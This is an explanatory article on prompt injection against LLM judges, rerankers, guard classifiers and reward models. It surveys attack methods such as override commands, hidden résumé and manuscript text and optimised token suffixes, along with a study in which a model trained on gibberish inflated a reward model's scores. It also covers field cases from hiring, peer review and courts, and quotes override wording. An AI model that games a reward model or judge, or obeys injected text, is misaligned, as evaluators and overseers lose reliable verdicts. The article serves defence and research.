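# Prompt injection against the scorers, filters and reward models that steer AI output

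## What are scorers, and why can the text they read change their verdict?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. An outsider writes text that ends up in the model's input, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The attack is best known from chatbots and automated assistants, where it can make the software send an email or leak a file. It also affects less visible components that only judge text and write nothing for the user. A *scorer* is any deployed component that reads text and returns a score, label or ranking that decides what happens next. Companies use scorers to rank search results, block harmful requests, grade work and choose among drafts. Outsiders often write the text that a scorer reads, and many of them want a good verdict.

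### Four kinds of scorer

An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to grade or compare texts. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) describes a recruitment system that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements and then supplies the CV. The recruiter may only ever open the CVs that score well. LLM judges are cheap, and they agree with people fairly often. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, a leading model of the time, matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other.

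A *reranker* reorders the documents that a search engine has retrieved, before a user or another model sees them. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) uses the example of a product recommender in which an LLM receives a query and a set of items, then ranks the items. Sellers want their products ranked high. If a second model writes an answer from the top few documents, the reranker also determines which sources that answer can use.

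A *guard classifier* labels inputs or outputs as allowed or blocked. A customer-service chatbot might use one to check what the customer typed before it reaches the main model, and another to check the reply before the customer sees it. Llama Guard is a well-known example. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the LLM judges that moderate content.

A *reward model* is trained to score how good an answer is. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, describes the usual construction as a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, with a final layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. Training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ the score of the other, and σ a function that turns the difference into a probability. This loss falls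 as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. Developers often use reward models to train chatbots, but they also use them in the running product. A maths tutor, for example, might draw several solutions from a model and show the student the one that the reward model rates highest, a procedure called *best-of-n*. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole. Generative reward models write a critique in words and behave much like LLM judges.

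### How the text reaches the judge

The template that Zheng and colleagues published for grading a single answer shows how developers put a judge's prompt together. It opens with an instruction to act as an impartial judge, followed by the criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail) and the required form of the verdict, a rating from 1 to 10. The user's question and the answer come next, with one line of text marking the start of the answer and another marking its end. A program fills in the question and the answer each time, and the rest of the prompt stays the same. The templates in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) have nearly the same parts, though the one for grading a single response puts the output format last, after the response.

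In their template for comparing two answers, Zheng and colleagues also tell the judge to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. The template doesn't cover answers that address the judge directly. Its designers were worried about bias, and the answers came from chatbots that had no incentive to manipulate the judge.

The model processes the template's start and end lines as more text, though they look like a boundary to the person who writes the template. Software cuts the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes its output from the entire sequence. Chat systems add roles, such as "system" for the developer's instructions and "user" for the customer's message, but the roles do not create separate inputs. *Templates for Chat Models*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software, explains that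 a chat template converts the list of messages into one string. The company's newer guide, *Chat templates*, says that these models continue a sequence of tokens with or without chat training.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that role tags mark privilege, so system prompts outrank user messages, and tool results should inform the model but not instruct it. Developers train models to respect this ranking, known as the instruction hierarchy. But the tags are part of the same input as the text they label, so models follow the ranking only as far as training has taught them to.

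Database programmers met a similar problem decades ago. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) draws this comparison in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, and traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. David C agrees about the flaw but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because it suggests that the same cure exists. A parameterised query marks which part is data, so the database engine can never execute that part. An LLM has no equivalent, since inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

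Scorers have a further difficulty because the text they read is supposed to affect their verdict. An assistant that summarises a web page, by contrast, can in principle report what the page contains without following any instructions in it.

### The judge as a function

Al Masoud and colleagues write the judge as a function, R = P(X, C). X is the text or texts being judged. C is the context, which consists of the task instructions, the criteria, any worked examples and the template. R is the result, which may be a score, a label, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with written reasons. Although X and C are separate arguments in the formula, the running model receives them joined together.

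Suppose an outsider controls one text, x, and adds a string d to it. The attack works if P(x + d, C) differs from P(x, C) in the outsider's favour although x + d is no better than x by the criteria in C. For a judge that compares answers a and b, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, turn this into something a computer can maximise. They add d to answer b and look for the d that makes

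Pr(judge picks b) − Pr(judge picks a)

as large as possible.

The words "no better" are needed because an applicant who adds a real qualification also changes the verdict, and should. Zheng and colleagues tested a clear case by taking 23 answers that contained numbered lists, having GPT-4 rephrase the list items without adding information, and putting the rephrased items in front of the originals. Two judges of that generation, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, preferred the padded version for 91.3% of the answers, and GPT-4 did so for 8.7%. The padding contained no instructions or false claims. Other cases are less clear. A CV may contain a hidden list of skills that the applicant really has, but the screening software cannot establish that from the text.

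### Instructions, evidence and optimised strings

The most direct way to get a better verdict is to give an *instruction to the scorer*, which is prompt injection in the strict sense. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested decision objective hijacking, in which text in a document instructs the reranker to drop its task and name that document as the most relevant. Attackers often put a separator before the instruction. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, list several: a phrase that cancels earlier instructions, special characters that disturb the layout, or a fake completion of the task, so that the model takes whatever follows as its next task. Attackers can use instructions against any scorer that gets its task from a prompt, which includes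 LLM judges, LLM-based rerankers, and guard classifiers that consist of an LLM with a written policy.

In *data injection*, the attacker plants false or hidden evidence for the scorer to read, but gives it no instruction. In the résumé study, Zhang and colleagues give the example of skill names written in the same colour as the page, which a recruiter cannot see but the software extracts from the PDF. They count this as a kind of prompt injection, though the strict sense of the term excludes it. An attacker can also try to change the scorer's criteria. In what Yin and colleagues call decision criteria hijacking, the document redefines what "relevant" means. This comes close to an instruction, but it leaves the ranking task in place.

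According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), filters can recognise instruction attacks by their command markers, while attacks through content call for checking whether several models reach consistent verdicts. Planted evidence can also affect more scorers than any other attack, because every scorer has to respond to content, including those that have never been given a prompt.

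The remaining route uses *token strings found by optimisation*, so the attacker does not need to think of anything persuasive. Maloyan and colleagues used a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which starts from a random suffix, uses the model's gradients to find token swaps that look likely to help, tries a number of them, keeps the best and repeats. On two small open models with about 3 billion parameters each, the resulting suffixes flipped 31.2% and 32.4% of verdicts. A plain handwritten appeal flipped about 5%, and random text of the same length flipped 1.2% and 1.5%. Successful suffixes with their tokens shuffled flipped only about 3%, so most of the effect depended on the order of the tokens.

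Such strings matter most for reward models that return only a number. These models don't follow commands in the ordinary sense, so an order to award full marks is just more text, which may push the number up or down. Some inputs still get absurdly high scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write answers, swapped every ordinary token for another according to a fixed random table, and gave the resulting nonsense to the reward model at the top of RewardBench 2, a public ranking. They used the scores to train the LLM and repeated the process. The reward model gave the nonsense an average of +43.78, against +17.48 for answers by OpenAI's GPT-5, and all 800 nonsense responses beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat a GPT-5 answer, so strangeness alone does not explain the result. The attack used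 only the reward model's scores, but it required 512 of them per training step.

Process reward models have the same weakness, to varying degrees. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), 100 optimised tokens raised the score from a small model of this type from 0.237 to 0.954. The tokens were mostly formatting and connectors such as "therefore", which are common in mathematical arguments. The score from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family rose only from 0.287 to 0.352.

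Guard classifiers are built in more varied ways. One that outputs only a label, without reading a policy, probably responds much like a numerical reward model, in that orders in the text have little effect but wording and token patterns can still change the label.

### Who the attacker is and what they can see

The attacker may be a *user*, who types directly into the system and can watch how it reacts, a capability NIST calls query access. The attacker may also be the *writer of a retrieved page*, who never interacts with the system but controls something it will later read. NIST calls this capability resource control and the attack indirect prompt injection. A third possibility is an *applicant*, who submits a document for a decision about themselves. Reward models fit these categories less well because the text they score usually comes from another model. An outsider would have to get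 the string into that model's answers, for instance through a page that the model quotes. In the gibberish experiment, the attacker was a model being trained.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, including its weights and gradients. In a *black-box* attack, they see only its answers. In the résumé study, Zhang and colleagues assume an applicant with even less access, who knows that employers use automated screening and controls every detail of a PDF, including its fonts, colours and layers, but cannot see the prompt or query the system. Researchers call this setting *no-box*. Attackers can partly make up for the lack of access because attacks can transfer from one model to another. Al Masoud and colleagues describe work by Raina and colleagues, who searched for short phrases on a small open model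 and found that these phrases also inflated the scores given by larger models, including GPT-3.5.

Some attackers can change the judge's instructions instead of the text it evaluates. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) distinguishes these attackers from content authors, who can only submit text for evaluation. Attackers with access to the instructions did better by 15 percentage points on average, as expected, since they can rewrite the judge's rules. Getting that access means breaking into the evaluation pipeline, and an ordinary applicant or web author doesn't have it.

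Poisoning is a different attack, in which someone tampers with the scorer's training so that the finished model already contains the fault. Al Masoud and colleagues report one experiment in which corrupting 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. Poisoning requires different defences, mainly control over data and suppliers. It is outside the subject here, which is attacks that use hostile text against a scorer its owner trained honestly.

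### Scoring formats and the success rate

What counts as a successful attack depends on what the owner has asked the scorer to do. There are four common formats.

| Format | The scorer reads | It returns | The attack succeeds when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | one text alone | a score or label | the score moves by a set amount, or the label changes |
| Pairwise | two texts | the better one | the verdict flips to the attacker's text |
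| Setwise | a small set | the best of the set | the scorer picks the attacker's text |
| Listwise | a whole list | an ordering | the attacker's text comes first |

Owners choose among these methods partly by how many model calls they need. Pointwise scoring needs one call per document, while comparing every pair in a list of n documents takes a number of calls that grows with n². The methods also differ in how sensitive they are to the order of the inputs, which *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) rates as low for pointwise reranking, medium for pairwise and high for listwise. An experimenter who ignores this can mistake the effect of a document's position for a successful attack. The pairwise protocol that Yin and colleagues follow therefore presents each pair in both orders. The reranker first judges the clean documents, and only a document it did not choose receives the injected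 text.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the scorer gives the verdict the attacker wanted. Researchers differ in what they count as a success. Maloyan and Namiot count a changed verdict in a comparison or a score change of at least 2 points, which as written would include a drop. In the suffix experiments, Maloyan and colleagues count only flips to the target answer. In the gibberish study, Zhang and colleagues count any response that outscores GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Yin and colleagues leave out cases where the model's output was invalid.

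These choices can change the reported success rate a good deal. The plain handwritten appeal in the suffix experiments worked about 5% of the time. In the study by Maloyan and Namiot, a closely related attack, a bare command, succeeded 60.1% of the time against Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a judge of similar size. The models, tasks, wording and counting rules all differed, so nobody can tell from the two figures alone how much each difference contributed.

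## Who has tried this on systems in use, and did it work?

Researchers can measure how often an attack succeeds because they carry it out themselves and see every verdict. Evidence from systems in use is patchier because manipulated documents are found afterwards, and the scorer's verdict on them is usually secret or lost. Most field cases therefore show only that someone attempted an attack, not that it worked. The largest body of field evidence comes from job applications.

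### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

For the résumé study, Zhang and colleagues worked with hireEZ, a recruitment-software company, and searched two collections. The first had 83,277 résumés, dated July 2024 to November 2025, from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The second had 113,405 résumés, going back to July 2019, from applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store applications. The team built two detectors, and hireEZ now runs both in its products.

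The cheaper detector looks for formatting that hides text. Simple rules flag any text in the PDF if its font is smaller than 4 points, its colour is almost identical to the background, or its rendered area has hardly any variation in brightness or hardly any ink. Only about 2% of résumés trigger a rule. GPT-5 then reads the flagged excerpts, without the rest of the résumé, and decides whether each is an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as the remains of a watermark.

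The other detector converts the pages to images, which show what a recruiter would see, and separately extracts all the text a machine would read. A model that handles both images and text then looks for words that appear in the extracted text but not in the images. This can catch hiding methods that no rule covers. But the model has to compare long documents in one pass, and it sometimes reports that visible text is missing.

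Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés. They both flagged 517 as manipulated, and people who checked 100 of these found no mistakes. The formatting detector alone flagged another 276, and in a sample of 100 of these, 60 were manipulated. The page comparison alone flagged 85, of which 41 were manipulated. Overall precision, the share of flagged résumés that contained hidden manipulation, was 86.1% for the formatting detector and 92.7% for the page comparison. The formatting detector is much faster and cheaper, taking 1.35 seconds and $0.0001 per résumé, against 24.82 seconds and $0.0134 for the page comparison. Zhang and colleagues used the formatting detector for their count because running it on the full collection costs about $20, compared with about $2,680 for the page comparison.

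The detector flagged 2,030 résumés: 993 in the matching product (1.19%) and 1,037 in the tracking systems (0.91%). Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss hidden text, but it also raises false alarms. If the 86.1% precision holds for both collections, about 280 of the 2,030 were flagged wrongly, and the combined share falls to 0.9%. There is little evidence on missed cases. The checkers found nothing in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but a sample that small is still compatible with a miss rate of almost 3%. The true share could be slightly below 1% or a few times higher.

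In the tracking systems, the share of manipulated résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The paper's abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits 2024 but not the decline that followed. The number of manipulated résumés in the matching product kept growing, because applications grew faster than the share fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the decline, but they tested neither explanation.

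### Mostly skills, rarely commands

Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained data injection only (90.5% in the matching product and 95.7% in the tracking systems). Applicants most often hid lists of skills, while others hid work experience, certificates, or requirements copied word for word from a job advertisement. Instructions to the scorer appeared in roughly 140 files, or about one résumé in 1,400. Around 60% of these combined several techniques, and most of the rest only gave a command. Zhang and colleagues found no optimised token strings, although much of the research literature is about them.

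Hidden skill lists already appear in the résumés from 2019, before employers commonly used LLMs for screening. Those applicants were presumably trying to fool keyword search, so much of what the study counts is an older trick that now reaches LLMs. Hiding skills may also be more sensible than hiding a bare command. Screening software often splits a résumé into fields such as skills, experience and education before matching it against the job. A command is likely to get lost in that step, whereas a hidden skill ends up in the skills field. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation but could not check it.

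The practice occurs across industries and education levels. Technology and media had the most cases, 279 in the matching product, but mainly because so many applicants work in those fields. Their rate was close to the average. Applicants with a master's degree had slightly higher rates than those with a bachelor's. Applicants with a PhD had the lowest, though that finding is based on seven people in one collection and five in the other.

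Detection depends heavily on the mix of manipulation techniques. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100, and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged more than 90% of all the résumés. These tools read only the extracted text, where a hidden list of programming languages looks the same as a visible one. The comparison somewhat favours the new detectors, because both had already flagged all 100 manipulated résumés.

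### Does it pay an applicant?

Nobody knows whether any of the 2,030 applicants got further than they would have otherwise. The résumé data didn't include hiring decisions, and the team chose not to test manipulated files on hireEZ's live system to avoid harming real applicants.

The nearest substitute for a test on a system in use is a set of controlled experiments by Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They wrote synthetic résumés for an IT support job and had a model rank ten at a time, in random order. The résumés shared one template and differed only in fields related to quality, mainly years of experience. They then added to one or more résumés a single sentence that contained no new qualification. One version praised the applicant as exceptionally well qualified. The other told the model to rate the applicant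 above everyone else whatever the résumé contained, and only this version is prompt injection in the strict sense.

The table shows how many places the only applicant using prompt injection gained on average over 100 rounds, and the share of rounds in which that applicant rose at all. Everyone in the equal pool had five years of experience, while the mixed pool had five applicants with ten years and five with five years.

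| Injecting applicant | Added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the equal pool | praise | 4.2 places (86.2%) | 0.6 places (7.4%) |
| Anyone in the equal pool | instruction | 4.1 places (85.4%) | 2.4 places (59.7%) |
| Stronger, mixed pool | praise | 1.5 places (59.2%) | 0.1 places (13.6%) |
| Stronger, mixed pool | instruction | 2.0 places (79.0%) | 1.0 places (49.0%) |
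| Weaker, mixed pool | praise | 3.0 places (41.0%) | 0.0 places (6.8%) |
| Weaker, mixed pool | instruction | 6.5 places (93.2%) | 2.6 places (45.6%) |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as badly as a ranker can. The applicant rose in about 86% of rounds, with average gains of more than 4 places. If the applicant is equally likely to start in any of ten places, the highest possible figures are 90%, because it is already first one time in ten, and 4.5 places, because its average starting place is 5.5.

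Injection by weaker applicants harms the employer more. If the model ranked the five less experienced people sixth to tenth before any injection, their average starting place was eighth. A gain of 6.5 places then moved them to between first and second on average, past people with twice their experience. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which seems too mild for DeepSeek-V3.2 when the injected text is an instruction. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but instructions worked about half the time.

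In further experiments, several applicants injected at once, and the benefit shrank as more of them did so. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and the equal pool, both the average gain and the success rate fell steadily, approaching zero once about eight of the ten had injected. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern under instructions. Baxi and colleagues explain this as competition for a fixed number of top places, where an injected sentence no longer sets an applicant apart once everyone uses it.

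Part of the decline is plain arithmetic. If k of n applicants inject and the model obediently puts all of them on top, their average gain is

(n − k) / 2.

If the model ranks all injectors first in a pool of ten applicants, each gains an average of 4.5 places when one applicant injects, 2.5 when five do, 1 when eight do and 0 when all ten do. The average gain therefore shrinks as more applicants inject, even if the model is just as easy to fool. The success rate is a better measure of the model's susceptibility. If eight applicants injected and the model moved them to the top in their original order, about two thirds of them would still rise past at least one of the two who had not. The measured rate was close to zero, so the injected sentence had also lost most of its influence over the model. The experiments did not measure what happens to honest applicants in such a pool.

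Injection is still rare among real applicants. At a rate of 1%, someone who injects in a pool of ten would be the only one about nine times out of ten. But that is weak evidence that injection helps an applicant. Baxi and colleagues tested only one job, two models and pools of ten. They fed the résumés directly to a model, with no software splitting them into fields first and no recruiter reviewing the result. They also did not test hidden skill lists, which nine in ten manipulating applicants use, so neither study measured the effect of that technique.

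### Hidden instructions in research papers

In peer review, the scorer is often a chatbot used unofficially by a reviewer, who pastes in the manuscript and asks for an assessment. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review and 32% allowed limited use. Reviewers use it anyway, and Lin reports an estimate that AI substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT came out.

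In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 preprints on arXiv contained hidden requests for positive reviews. Most were in computer science. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including KAIST, Peking University and Columbia, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The requests were written in white or tiny text, and one paper dated from December 2024.

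Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three a request for a recommendation to accept, and two both. The remaining three contained an outline of the whole review, with strengths to praise and harmless weaknesses to mention. Many of the texts were nearly identical, which suggests that researchers copied them from one another. Lin found none on four other preprint servers or in published journal articles. He considers 18 a lower bound, since an author can put the text into the version that reviewers get and remove it before the paper becomes public.

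Some of the researchers called the practice inappropriate, and at least one planned to withdraw a paper. Others defended it as a trap for reviewers who break the rules. Lin rejects that defence because a trap needs only a neutral instruction that exposes AI use, while these instructions all favoured the author. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also rejected it in 2025, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). They called such prompts scientific misconduct even though their reviewers were not allowed to use LLMs, and compared the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who is not allowed to accept it. For 2026, ICML listed prompt injection with collusion as abuse of peer review and threatened cascading desk rejections (rejections without review). South Korea issued guidelines banning hidden prompts in September 2026, according to a headline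 in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

None of the 2025 cases included evidence that a hidden prompt had changed a review. Lin tested some hidden prompts and found they had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for critical comments. In controlled studies, the prompts do change AI reviews, though *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race (2026)* notes large differences between models.

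The best evidence from real use comes from conferences. ICML's 2025 statement had allowed hidden prompts that only detect AI use, and for 2026 the organisers put one into every submitted paper. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) explains that these prompts tell an LLM to include telltale phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hidden prompts caught 398 reviewers who had broken the rules on LLMs and had also submitted papers. The organisers rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions.

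Hidden text in a manuscript reaches the chatbots that reviewers use and changes what the chatbots write. But adding a harmless phrase is a much smaller request than raising a score, and a model that complies with one may refuse the other. The organisers also cannot know how many rule-breaking reviewers they missed because a model ignored the prompt or a reviewer noticed the phrases and deleted them.

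The organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, copied the method for their December 2026 meeting, which left some reviewers confused about who had planted the prompts. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, told The Transmitter that he initially rejected the first paper he reviewed because he thought its authors had hidden a prompt in it. He changed his mind when he found hidden prompts in a second paper. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same text in all four papers assigned to her and in the conference's version of her own. The committee has told reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the papers.

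### The November 2026 retraction

In October 2026 a Taylor & Francis journal, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, published an article by five researchers at Northeast Forestry University in China that still contained instructions to an AI reviewer. The text told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, write a positive review and avoid negative points. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, pointed it out on LinkedIn (Jones, *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, 2026). The publisher investigated and retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

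This case is better documented than the earlier ones. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), drawing on Retraction Watch, adds that the researchers confirmed to the publisher that they had inserted the prompt. They put it in a revised version of the manuscript, in white one-point type inside the data availability statement. The paper passed peer review, but there is no public evidence that any reviewer or editor gave the manuscript to an LLM, so the prompt may have played no part in its acceptance. The hidden text did get past everyone who handled the revised manuscript, and it also survived the final copyediting, a step that Jones quotes Arsel as saying publishers have handed to machines.

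Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second find, by Nick Brown, who investigates errors and misconduct in research. He searched Google Scholar for typical injection phrases and opened a preprint on the server SSRN. He then searched the PDF for the word "Ignore" and found a tiny text box inside a figure, in exactly the colour of the graph, containing an instruction to write a balanced but ultimately good review. The journal's version of the paper has no such box. Lin had expected such instructions to be gone by the time a paper appears in print, and Brown could find this one only because the preprint stayed online. It is unknown whether the journal's reviewers received the version with the box.

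### Hidden text in court filings

Courts have begun to use AI tools to summarise filings, and litigants have an interest in what the summaries contain. In 2025 Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned that a summarising tool reads a document's whole text layer, including words that the judge cannot see. He thought that hidden instructions might bias a summary, skew a compliance check or influence a triage system. A triage system would fully count as a scorer, because it decides how a court handles a case.

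Mike Masnick described a US example on Techdirt in August 2026. A plaintiff without a lawyer had filed a motion for a default judgment in Connecticut's Superior Court on July 24. In tiny white text, repeated several times, the plaintiff instructed any AI model that processed the document to agree with it and to work towards reversing a clerk's earlier refusal. The court found the text and ordered the plaintiff to explain why it should not impose sanctions. The plaintiff replied with more hidden text, this time nonsense, and hid a greeting and a link to a video in filings on the morning of the hearing.

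The plaintiff told the court that the instructions were an audit to check whether anyone was reading the filings, after some earlier orders had consisted of the single word "DENIED". The plaintiff said the later messages were a joke. As with the preprints, the audit defence fits badly with the wording, because a test of whether an AI was reading would not need to ask for a favourable result.

The plaintiff in Connecticut clearly attempted an injection, and the court's order quotes it in full, but no one has shown that it changed a verdict. The plaintiff claimed to be auditing the court's AI systems, but nothing Masnick reproduces shows that the court used AI on the filing, so the instructions may never have reached a model. Masnick also mentions a Brazilian labour court that fined lawyers for a similar attempt earlier in 2026, and informal tests by lawyers in which some AI models pointed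 out hidden text and others did not.

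## How far can a text raise its own score with an LLM judge?

Experiments on LLM judges cover attackers with very different resources. Some attacks require only the ability to submit a text. Others require a model to test them on, and the most technical require the weights of a model similar to the judge.

### Plain commands

The simplest attack is an order to ignore earlier instructions and award full marks. Maloyan and Namiot compared it with three more elaborate attacks. *Word bombardment* puts a string of long, rare words before the order. It comes from the winning entry in a competition on the data-science platform Kaggle, where entrants wrote essays to make LLM judges disagree. *Contextual misdirection* puts text on the right topic and a break in the formatting before the order. In *adaptive search*, a program repeatedly varies the attack text and keeps the versions that work best on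 the judge. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan's thesis, reuses the data and reports that adaptive search takes 1,000 model calls per attack.

| Judge | Plain command | Word bombardment | Contextual misdirection | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
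| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude-3-Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

Each success rate covers 200 attempts, 50 from each of four tasks, so the margin of error is up to 7 points either way. The plain command beat word bombardment on every judge, although the differences for GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus are within that margin. It clearly beat contextual misdirection only on Llama-3.2-3B, where it also did about as well as adaptive search. Adaptive search did better on the other judges. Elaborate wording alone therefore doesn't reliably help an attacker, while feedback from the judge usually does. GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus were less vulnerable than the small open models, but both are now several generations old.

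These rates are somewhat too high for an ordinary applicant or author, because they appear to combine results for outsiders with results for attackers who can edit the judge's instructions. Outsiders alone averaged 42.3% with the plain command and 53.2% with adaptive search.

The task made a large difference too. The plain command succeeded 63.4% of the time when the judge had to predict which answer people would prefer, but 38.9% of the time in code review. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that preference judgements are more subjective and so easier to sway.

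Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built RobustJudge, a larger benchmark with 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 judge models. They had a small model write a deliberately poor answer to each task and checked by hand that it was poor. The judge then either scored this answer alone or compared it with a good reference answer. The strongest attack combined several handwritten tricks, such as a fake end to the task followed by new orders. On machine translation, it succeeded in 94.55% of cases when the judge scored the answer alone and 51.06% when the judge compared two answers.

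The attack success rate in RobustJudge can be high even when scores rise only slightly. RobustJudge subtracts any change in the answer's measured quality from the change in its score, and counts every positive result as a success. A one-point rise can be enough, and so can no rise at all if the injected text lowers the measured quality and the judge doesn't lower the score. Seven attacks on GPT-5 had an average success rate of 82.82%, but the average adjusted rise was only about 1.2 points on a 10-point scale. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B did far worse against an order to ignore the context, with an average adjusted rise of 8.6 points.

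In the comparisons, an attack counts as successful whenever the judge fails to pick the reference answer, even if the judge would have made that mistake without the attack. By that count, attacks succeeded 74.0% of the time on summaries of code and 69.6% on summaries of news articles, against roughly 30% on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Attacks succeeded most often on code summaries here but least often on code review in Maloyan and Namiot's study, so a technical subject does not protect a judge by itself. It probably matters more whether the criteria point to one right answer.

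The 5% that Maloyan and colleagues measured for a handwritten appeal also came from comparisons. When RobustJudge used its most basic prompt template for comparing translations, even its strongest attack succeeded only 10% to 14% of the time on three of four small judges, though it succeeded 42.5% of the time on the fourth, Mistral-7B.

### Commands hidden in a PDF

A command hidden from human readers must still work on the model. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Easily Fooled?* with sums such as 1 + 2, which any current model can do. They added a line in black or white text at the top of a PDF, telling the model to skip the question and give a particular answer. GPT-4o accepted a correct sum as true when the file had no such line, but answered "false" when a line in either color told it to. In a spot check with screenshots of two files, none of the six models in the study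 could detect the white text.

White text like that in the retracted biomechanics paper can therefore reach a model and change its answer, provided that the software passes on the PDF's text and not only an image. But the arithmetic test used a one-line sum and did not measure how many points a hidden command adds to a paper's rating. A peer review is very different, because the model reads thousands of words and the user may have asked for critical comments, a request that made Lin's hidden prompts fail.

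### Phrases and strings found by search

Research on attacking LLM judges began with optimised text. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a *universal* phrase, meaning one that raises the score of any text it follows. They built it one word at a time. If δ is the phrase so far, the next word is the w that maximises

E[s(x + δ + w)],

the average score s over a small set of training texts x. The search tries every word in an English word list, keeps the best and moves on to the next position. It used only 40 summaries or 24 chatbot replies as training texts, and it ran on FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

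Four words were enough to make that model give scores close to the maximum. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for overall quality rose from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for chatbot replies. Comparisons were much harder to manipulate. The best phrase raised a text's average probability of winning only from 50% to 57%, and the other three added between 1 and 4 percentage points.

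Raina and colleagues attribute the difference to the phrase having an easier task in absolute scoring, where it only has to push the input into some odd region where the model happens to give high scores. In a comparison, the same phrase has to beat whatever clean text it is paired with, and do so from both positions, because the search tests both orders. They measured both methods by the average rank of the attacked text, so the difference doesn't come from a stricter definition of success in comparisons. RobustJudge's 94.55% and 51.06% show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because its two definitions of success differ so much.

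Transfer to other judges was uneven. Phrases found by searching on FlanT5-xl worked well on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 when the judge rated how well a reply continued a conversation. They worked less well when the stronger models rated overall quality, and the results for summaries were mixed. On GPT-3.5, shorter phrases sometimes did better than longer ones, possibly because the extra words suited only FlanT5-xl. Raina and colleagues tested transfer only for absolute scoring.

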